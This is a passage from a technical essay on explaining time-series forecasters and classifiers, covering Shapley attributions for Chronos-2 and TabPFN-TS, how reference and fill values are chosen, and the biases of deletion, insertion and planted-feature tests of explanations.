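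Hertel and colleagues sort the inputs into seven groups, four periods of past load and three covariates, and run each model on all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of these groups. They then use the results in the Shapley formula, which gives exact values for the groups but doesn't divide the credit among individual hours. An explanation takes about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS.

| What the program withholds | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
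|---|---|---|
| The oldest load values | Shorter history | Shorter history |
| More recent load values | Missing-value marker | Rows dropped |
| A covariate | Covariate removed | Covariate removed |
| Everything | Mean load of the past 48 weeks | Mean load of the past year |

Leaving inputs out works differently in the two models because they represent a series differently. TabPFN-TS treats each hour as a row in a table and can't handle a missing load value, but it can work with fewer rows. Chronos-2 keeps the hours in sequence, internally replacing a missing value with zero and adding a marker that distinguishes it from a measured zero. According to *Chronos-2* (2026), the model represents unknown future values the same way. Chronos-2 can also run without covariates, since the original paper, *Chronos-2* (2025), describes an attention layer that works with a single series or a group of related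 ones.

The next table gives each group's share of the total absolute credit over a year of forecasts.

| Group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load two to four weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load two to seven days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Sunday or public holiday | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
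| Solar irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

For Chronos-2, the last 24 hours get almost as much credit as the oldest period, which covers about 7,500 hours at the model's maximum history length. The covariates get 11% of the credit, yet running Chronos-2 without them raises its average error from 156 to 214 megawatts. They matter mostly on particular days, such as those around holidays or when the weather changes.

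The individual explanations make sense to anyone who knows the grid. Warmer weather lowers the forecast on cold days, when people use electric heating. Less sunshine raises it, because rooftop solar panels supply less power. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, the holiday variable raised the forecast and the previous day's low load lowered it, and the resulting forecast was too low.

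This is encouraging, but we would expect plausible patterns from any reasonable explanation of an accurate model. Hertel and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with fill values, so their study doesn't show whether withholding inputs gives better explanations.

### The forecast from no inputs

Even here, a reference returns when the program withholds everything. A model can't forecast from an empty input, so Hertel and colleagues supply the mean load themselves. With seven groups, the step from the empty set to group i has a weight of 1/7 in the Shapley formula:

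$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{7}\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \text{terms that do not contain } v(\varnothing)$$

Raising the supplied mean by 70 megawatts therefore lowers every group's score by 10 megawatts. Suppose the overall mean is 6,300 megawatts but the average load at 3 a.m. is 4,900. If the analyst used the 3 a.m. average for the 3 a.m. forecast, each group's score would rise by 200 megawatts, which is more than the model's typical error, and some scores could change sign. Both sets of scores are correct, but those based on the overall mean explain why the forecast differs from the average load, while those based on the 3 a.m. mean explain why it differs from the average load at 3 a.m.

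Choosing an output for the case where every input is left out is easier than designing a reference series. The output is in units that a grid operator understands, and the analyst doesn't have to work out how the model responds to a flat line. SHAPformer doesn't require this choice because it has learned a forecast for that case. That forecast should be close to the average load in its training data, so a different training period would give a different reference.

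Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, extend the method to two more models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. They supply the mean whenever the program withholds all four load periods. Their description suggests that they do this even when covariates are still present, which would affect the scores. In a random order, a covariate comes before all four load periods one time in five, and adding it would then change nothing. A covariate that otherwise always raises the forecast by 100 megawatts would be credited with only 80, and the other 20 would go to past load.

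The calendar covariates used by Kreusel and colleagues also contain information about the load. One of them gives the average past load for the same hour and weekday. Kreusel and colleagues compute these averages from the full history and don't recompute them when they withhold part of it. They do this deliberately to learn how much a model relies on the calendar profile, but a model run "without past load" therefore still receives a summary of past load. In their results, the calendar gets 20–34% of the credit on holidays and at most 14% on other days.

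### Are long gaps familiar to these models?

A model can run on data with a gap without having learned to forecast well across it. Withholding the two middle periods of load leaves Chronos-2 with the last day, a gap of 27 days, and then the older data. Withholding the three most recent periods leaves a gap of four weeks just before the forecast. The second case is probably closer to the model's training data, because Chronos-2 marks missing values and unknown future values in the same way. Unlike a long gap in the middle, a gap just before the forecast should give the model much the same input as a forecast that starts four weeks earlier.

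The available evidence covers short histories, not gaps. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 beats a simple baseline when given one week of data and stops improving at about 16 weeks. The baseline copies the last day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). Its average error is 326 megawatts, compared with 549 for TabPFN-TS given one week of data.

Of the 128 subsets, 24 contain some load from the last seven days but nothing older. TabPFN-TS probably forecasts poorly on most of these, but the Shapley values still include them. Part of the 29% credit for the oldest data may therefore reflect how poorly the model forecasts without a long history. That is a real property of the model, but it is weak evidence of how the model uses old data when it has a full year. An analyst could measure the forecast error for each subset with almost no extra computation, because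 the explanation already requires all 128 forecasts.

Some models fill in any missing values they are given. Kreusel and colleagues note that TimesFM-3 would replace gaps with zeros or interpolate across them, which can leak the withheld information, so they passed the gaps directly to the model's internal mask. An analyst who gave the model a series with missing values without using the mask would have used filled-in values without knowing it.

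### When a missing value is evidence

In hospital data, a missing value often means nobody ordered a test. In *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations*, Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) measured how informative such gaps are. They trained a classifier on six hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be on mechanical ventilation in a later four-hour window. Most measurements were missing more than 90% of the time.

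Bing and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random ventilated patient above a random patient who was not ventilated. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.811 with the measured values and the pattern of missing entries, and 0.796 with the pattern alone. They explain that staff take more measurements when a patient is visibly getting worse.

The classifier GRU-D was designed for missing values, so an analyst can mark a test result as missing and see how the prediction changes. But the model would treat the patient as someone who was not tested. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for an untested patient, 35% on average for tested patients, and 25% for a tested patient with a normal result. Withholding the normal result lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 10%, so this reassuring result gets an attribution of +15 percentage points. That attribution combines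 +25 for being tested with −10 for the result itself.

SHAPformer avoids this problem because its training masks groups at random, so a gap carries no information about the rest of the series. A hospital model would need separate markers for values that nobody measured and values that the analyst withheld, and training would have to apply the second marker at random.

Separate scores for a value and its availability also help. Nixtla's NeuralForecast library provides them for past values, although the example plots in its tutorial add the two together. By default, its integrated gradients method uses a reference of all zeros, which sets both the values and the availability flags to zero. This is closer to "nothing is available" than a series of measured zeros, but it means little if the model was trained only on complete series. The flags also take values such as 0.5 on the path from the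 reference to the input, although a measurement is either available or not.

### Models that already exist

Most classifiers in use were not trained with random gaps. Hertel and colleagues suggest that developers could also train other kinds of models on random subsets of their inputs, which might make the models more robust to faulty data. This seems worth trying for a new model, especially one that must handle sensor failures anyway.

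Retraining an existing model produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. On the TransnetBW data, SHAPformer and the ordinary Transformer were almost equally accurate, but SHAPformer's explanations ranked past load as most important, while the Transformer's emphasised the hour and the weekday. Hertel and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two networks learned. If they are right, an explanation of the retrained network could misrepresent the one in use. A surrogate trained on masked series carries the same risk. Someone who has to explain a defibrillator's existing classifier therefore still needs a fill value or a reference series.

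## What tests of explanations can say about the choice

Someone who has to explain an existing classifier could try several references, test the resulting explanations, and keep the reference that does best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure how well an explanation reflects a model in "several inequivalent ways". Not all of these help in choosing a reference. For example, one test is whether the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′), but integrated gradients passes it with any reference.

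The most common test is the deletion test. A program masks the cells that an explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how far the model's output moves. If the explanation has found the cells that matter, the output should move quickly. But the test needs its own fill value for the masked cells.

### Why a deletion test favours its own fill value

The earlier temperature forecast gave yesterday a weight of 0.1 and today a weight of 0.9. Integrated gradients ranked yesterday first when the reference was two average days, and today first when it was two warm days. The table shows how much the forecast changes when a deletion test masks yesterday or today.

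| Fill value in the test | Masking yesterday | Masking today | Reference that ranks the more influential step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average day) | 0.1 | 0 | Two average days |
| 1 (warm day) | 0 | 0.9 | Two warm days |

To use a masking test to choose between the two references, an analyst must first pick one of them as the fill value. In a linear model, masking a cell lowers the output by exactly the credit the cell gets when the reference equals the fill value, so the test favors that reference. In a nonlinear model, the drop only approximately equals the credit, but the test probably still favors the reference that matches the fill.

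Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the fill value also affects which attribution method wins. Their deletion score adds up the model's outputs after each masking step, and a lower score is better. For a linear model with zero fill, a cell with weight wᵢ keeps contributing wᵢxᵢ to the output until the program masks it. If u₁ is the first cell masked, u₂ the second and so on, the score is

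$$\mathrm{Del} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (k-1)\, w_{u_k} x_{u_k} + \text{constant}$$

The sum is smallest when the largest products come first, because they then have the smallest multipliers. With products of 5 and 3, masking the 5 first leaves outputs of 3 and 0, while masking the 3 first leaves 5 and 0. Integrated gradients and occlusion, both with a zero reference, rank cells by this product, so no other method can produce a smaller sum.

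Now suppose the test adds random noise to a cell instead of replacing it. The output then changes by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the cell's value. If the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, masking a set S of cells typically moves the output by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}$$

This grows fastest when the cells with the largest absolute weights come first. Plain gradients rank cells that way, so they are now optimal. In the temperature example, an explanation scores higher for ranking yesterday first under zero fill and today first under noise.

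Picard and colleagues' proof for the noise case contains a small error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so on average it raises the output through any cell with a positive weight. The order they call optimal would therefore give the highest score instead of the lowest. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights.

### Eleven fill values for photographs

Picard and colleagues also tested this on deep networks that classify photographs. They scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 network with 11 fill values, including zero, the average colour, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test changed a lot with the fill value, and was just as unstable for a vision transformer.

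An insertion test instead starts from an image made only of fill values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. For ResNet50 this gave a more stable ranking, but 80% of the score came from images far outside the training distribution. Picard and colleagues suggest that the test mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar inputs. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not make the ranking stable either.

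An explanation can also be tuned to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations of image classifiers directly for the insertion and deletion curves. The paper evaluates these explanations with two kinds of fill because the choice affects the scores. A high score with the fill used during optimisation would be weak evidence that an explanation is right.

One way to avoid this circularity is to judge fill values directly, without ranking any explanations. Picard and colleagues measured two properties of each fill. They estimated how much information it removes by how far the network's raw class scores shrink, and they measured how plausible the filled image is by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the usual fills did well on both, and those that removed more information generally produced less plausible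 images. For most of the fills, the network still confidently predicted a class when the image contained nothing but fill values.

Filling removed parts of the input with generated values did not resolve the trade-off, because the generator can restore the information the classifier relied on. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an inpainting model replaces the removed snow with more snow. The same happens in time series when a generator restores a time step from its neighbours.

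Picard and colleagues therefore optimise a fill image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations in the layer before the last as close to zero as possible. The final layer then receives almost nothing, and its constant terms determine the output. To keep the image realistic, they fix the strength r of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and adjust only the phases φ:

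$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\, \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here f_ℓ is the network up to that layer and 𝓕⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. This image removed information more efficiently than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this image, because small activations lead almost directly to small class scores. The network's output for the image isn't necessarily neutral, since the constant terms can give some classes higher scores than others. The image also looks very different from one network to the next.

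These results are all for images. The recipe could be applied to a time-series classifier, but fixing the strength of each frequency does less to keep an ECG plausible than it does for an image. The main spike of a heartbeat forms because many frequencies line up at one moment, so a series with the right frequency strengths and the wrong phases could look like noise.

### Twenty-three fill values for time series

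The closest counterpart for time series is *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), which combined 23 fill values with 12 attribution methods, five network architectures and five single-channel data sets. Its test masks every series twice, once starting with the highest-ranked stretches and once with the lowest-ranked. With a good fill and a good explanation, the prediction collapses early the first time and holds the second time. If it collapses both times, the fill has probably pushed the series off-distribution. A test that masks only the highest-ranked stretches would not reveal this.

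Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how far apart the two curves are with how consistently they differ across series. The table shows the best fill for several combinations when each masked stretch covers 2.5% of the series.

| Data set | Network | Best fill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | ResNet | Straight line across the gap | 0.453 |
| FordB (engine noise) | ResNet | Mean of the masked stretch | 0.526 |
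| Fetal ECG | ResNet | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.813 |
| Fetal ECG | Inception | Zero or the series mean | 0.716 |
| Fetal ECG | Fully connected | Half actual value, half noise | 0.834 |
| Wafer (anomaly detection) | ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.460 |

The best fill differs between two sets of engine recordings and, within one of them (FordA), between healthy and faulty engines. It also differs between networks trained on the same ECGs. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right fill depends on both the data and what the network has learned to use. This is a problem for generators, which learn only from the data.

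As defaults, they recommend the series mean, zero and the Laplace filter. These are close to being a single recommendation. The mean and zero have identical scores in every combination they list, as one would expect if each series has a mean of zero. The Laplace filter replaces a value with

$$x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}$$

which is also close to zero wherever the series is smooth.

A high score doesn't mean a fill is plausible. On Wafer, some of the fills with the highest average scores across all networks were among the most drastic. One of them, which Šimić and colleagues had included as an example of a bad fill, replaced readings with 100 times the largest value in the series.

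They also point out that an analyst has to choose the fill before the test but can judge it only afterwards. They therefore run the test with several fills and give more weight to those under which at least one attribution method does well. The weight is the square of the best score. In their example, the best score is 0.451 with mean fill and 0.049 with noise, so the ranking from mean fill counts about 84 times as much as the ranking from noise.

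This protects against useless fills, but it could also favour fills that match the references the attribution methods use. Occlusion of single values ranked first overall and integrated gradients second among the methods that work on every architecture. Both used the Captum library's default reference of zero, which was also one of the best fills. The match can't fully explain the ranking, because occlusion also led on FordA when the test filled each gap by repeating the last value before it. But Šimić and colleagues never ran one attribution method with two different references, so their results rank fills and methods but not references.

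Rankings of methods don't transfer reliably between tests either. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks that highlights broad regions, came near the top in their study. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 methods to 90 ECG classifiers, and Grad-CAM came last. Masking 30% of the input in the order given by Grad-CAM lowered the AUROC only to 0.92. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, the level of guessing. Some of that gap may come from the masking, because masking scattered points creates many small jumps in the series, while masking a broad region creates only two.

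Researchers have started to report results for more than one fill. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) gives deletion scores for three kinds of masking. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests a classifier whose inputs are lists of probabilities, one for each stretch of the series. Probabilities must sum to 1 and a list of zeros does not, so the paper also tests filling with equal probabilities and with the training mean, which both sum to 1.

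*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) uses four fills for masked values, either constant or random and based on either one time step or the whole data set. It measures the effect of masking on a committee of other accurate classifiers. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one network, but the explanation may need to reveal those quirks.

An attribution method that uses the same fill value as a test should have an advantage on that test, but it doesn't always score higher. *NVExplain* (2026) tests explanations of forecasts by replacing the highest-ranked past values with the channel's mean, and TimeSHAP also removes events by inserting the mean. On the electricity transformer readings in ETTh1, TimeSHAP passed this test for 99.1% of the forecast steps, compared with 83.8% for integrated gradients. On influenza data, it passed for only 44.4%,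 compared with 76.1% for integrated gradients.

### Effects that cancel

A deletion test can also mislead because of how it adds up the changes. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability, and four points, A to D, have separate effects on it. Masking A lowers the probability by 30 percentage points, masking B raises it by 30, and masking either C or D alone lowers it by 5.

| Points masked | Probability after each step | Net change | Sum of the changes |
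|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50%, 20%, 50% | 0 | 60 points |
| C, then D | 50%, 45%, 40% | 10 points | 10 points |

A test that masks both points at once and looks at the net change would prefer an explanation that ranks C and D first. Jang and colleagues argue that such tests had made integrated gradients look worse than it was and had favoured methods that pick out points with effects in the same direction. Their alternative, the step-by-step masking score from the earlier sections, is called cumulative prediction difference:

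$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1$$

Here F gives the probabilities of all classes, x_k is the series after the program has masked the k highest-ranked points, and K is the total number of points it masks. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes, so with two classes each change counts twice.

On MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, the two ways of scoring rank four methods in opposite orders. The first column of numbers shows the share of predictions that stay the same when the test replaces 20% of the points with zeros all at once, and lower is better. The second shows the cumulative difference for K = 50, also with zeros as replacements, and higher is better.

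| Method | Predictions unchanged | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| Extremal masks | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

In another comparison, Jang and colleagues masked 10% of the points at once. When they ranked points by the size of their integrated gradients, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they took the signs into account, so that the points supporting the prediction came first, the share fell to 85.5%. With extremal masks, it was 93.0%. The integrated gradients were the same in both runs, so in the older test the sorting rule alone can move a method from behind its competitors to ahead of them.

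The new score corrects for cancellation but still needs a fill value. The zero fill used above is the same as the reference in integrated gradients and TIMING. Jang and colleagues repeated some of the tests using averages as the fill instead.

| Data and points masked | Fill | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 50 points | Zero | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.366 |
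| MIMIC-III, 50 points | Average | – | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| MIMIC-III, 10% | Zero | 0.522 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| MIMIC-III, 10% | Average | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Boiler, 10% | Zero | 0.747 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Boiler, 10% | Average | 0.752 | 0.759 | 1.259 |

On MIMIC-III, TIMING clearly beats GradientSHAP with one fill but only ties with it when the fill changes. On the boiler data, TIMING has a large lead with both fills, which is much better evidence that its explanations find influential points. Wafer and Freezer, two other data sets in the study, can't be used for this check. Each method scores the same on them with either fill, presumably because their average is already zero.

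FIT and WinIT, which use generated fill values, score only 0.015 and 0.020 on MIMIC-III when the test fills with zeros. Both give little credit to a reading that a generator can predict, even though setting that reading to zero can change the output a lot. Their low scores may therefore reflect this mismatch with the test as much as poor explanations. Plain occlusion, which replaces values with zeros or noise, scores only 0.016, so using a fill similar to the test's isn't enough to score well.

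Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate the cumulative score by alternating between points with positive and negative effects. For example, a classifier might start at a probability of 50%, with two points that each add 3 to its raw score and two that each subtract 3. Masking the two positive points and then the two negative ones takes the probability from 50% to 4.7%, 0.2%, 4.7% and back to 50%, for a total change of about 100 percentage points. Alternating between positive and negative points switches the probability between 50% and 4.7%, for a total of about 181. All four points are equally influential, but alternating scores higher because it keeps returning the probability to 50%, where it is most sensitive to changes in the raw score.

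### Planted features

Another kind of test avoids fill values by using artificial data. The researcher plants a pattern in some cells of each series, trains a model to recognise it, and checks whether the explanation highlights those cells. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses planted cells to test explanations of forecasts, because tests on real data depend on "protocol judgment calls".

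In 2020, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues published the best-known early benchmark of this kind for time series, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They created 70 data sets, most with 50 channels and 50 time steps, and usually added 1 to the planted cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They also ran deletion tests in which they replaced masked values with new draws from the background distribution, which they could do only because they had generated the data themselves. These values were more realistic than zeros, but a series with only half of its planted pattern would still have been new to the model.

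Ismail and colleagues found that many explanations identified the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps. They also found that a steep fall in accuracy was a poor sign of a good explanation, because the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall. These methods highlighted many irrelevant cells and missed many planted ones.

Jang and colleagues' own results conflict in a similar way on Switch-Feature, an artificial data set. ContraLSP and extremal masks recover the planted points much better than TIMING, but TIMING has the highest cumulative difference.

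| Method | Precision | Recall | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| Extremal masks | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |

ContraLSP is clearly the better method if the planted points are the right answer. But Jang and colleagues argue that the model may not use the planted points, so they give more weight to the cumulative difference, which measures the model's behaviour directly.

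In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test more systematically. They planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves or trends in series of 150 steps. The two classes differed in either the strength or the length of the pattern, which gave eight data sets. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion on each.

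On seven of the eight data sets, explanations matched the planted window better for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern. In the deletion test, explanations did better for class 0 on six of the eight. For individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a good score on one test barely predicted a good score on the other. The design may account for some of the difference between classes, because the deletion test masked 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1 when their patterns differed in length. But the two tests also conflicted on data sets where 60 steps were masked for both classes.

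A reference can have the best average score and still produce poor explanations for some classes. For example, if most heartbeats in a test set are normal, poor explanations of the abnormal ones may barely lower the average.

### When the model doesn't use the whole planted feature

The first part of Jang and colleagues' objection is that a model may need only some of the planted cells. Baer and colleagues suspect that their networks recognised a level shift by its edges. Suppose the planted shift covers steps 3 to 6 of the series (2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2) and the model is the jump detector, which subtracts step 2 from step 3. With a flat reference at 2, integrated gradients gives all the credit to step 3. This attribution describes the model correctly, but the test would count three of the four planted cells as missed.

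A model may also use something outside the planted cells. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package for creating such data sets. The package adds a pattern to a background signal, records the pattern's position, and measures how well an explanation matches it. The usual defence of these tests is that a highly accurate model must be using the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer warns that this defence fails when the data also contain an unintended difference between the classes, such as in signal statistics.

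Normalisation can create one. In one of the 2025 data sets, both classes contain a sine wave that lasts 60 of the 150 steps, with an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. The background noise has a variance of 1, so the variance of a whole series is about

$$1 + \tfrac{60}{150}\cdot\tfrac{1^2}{2} = 1.2 \quad \text{or} \quad 1 + \tfrac{60}{150}\cdot\tfrac{2^2}{2} = 1.8$$

Baer and colleagues standardise the series before training, apparently one at a time. The background noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. By a rough calculation, the noise outside the planted window would be enough on its own to identify the class in about nine series out of ten. The two networks were at least 99.7% accurate on this data set, so they probably used the wave as well, but accuracy doesn't show how much they relied on the wave or the noise. An explanation that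 attributed importance to the background could therefore be correct and still score lower.

The objection therefore undermines close comparisons between methods. It is weaker against a test in which an explanation does no better than random on a simple task, particularly if the researcher has checked that a model can't identify the class without the planted cells.

The test would depend on a reference even if the model used exactly the planted cells. Each series x is the sum of a background n and a pattern that is zero outside the planted window. If the analyst used n as the reference, x − n would be zero outside the window, so integrated gradients would give no credit there. Its precision would be perfect even if the model relied partly on the background. Treating the pattern's recorded position as the correct answer already assumes that "absence" means the same background without the pattern,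 and nobody has a recording of that background for a real heartbeat.

### Fill values that occur in use

A deletion test can support a choice of reference when the fill value represents an event that can happen. Suppose the jump detector monitors a machine, and an engineer wants to know which faulty reading would change its output most. The series is (2, 2, 6, 2), and the normal output is 4.

| Fault | Output if step 2 is faulty | Output if step 3 is faulty | Reference whose credits match the changes |
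|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor repeats the previous reading | 4 | 0 | Flat line at 2 |
| Sensor reports zero | 6 | −2 | Flat line at 0 |

The engineer should use the first reference if the sensors usually fail by freezing, and the second if they usually drop to zero. Records of past faults can show which failure is more common. The altered series may be off-distribution, but that isn't an objection here, because the detector will have to process such a series when the fault occurs. A cardiologist who wants to know why a classifier labeled a heartbeat abnormal has no comparable event to simulate, so a deletion test can't settle the choice of reference for that question.
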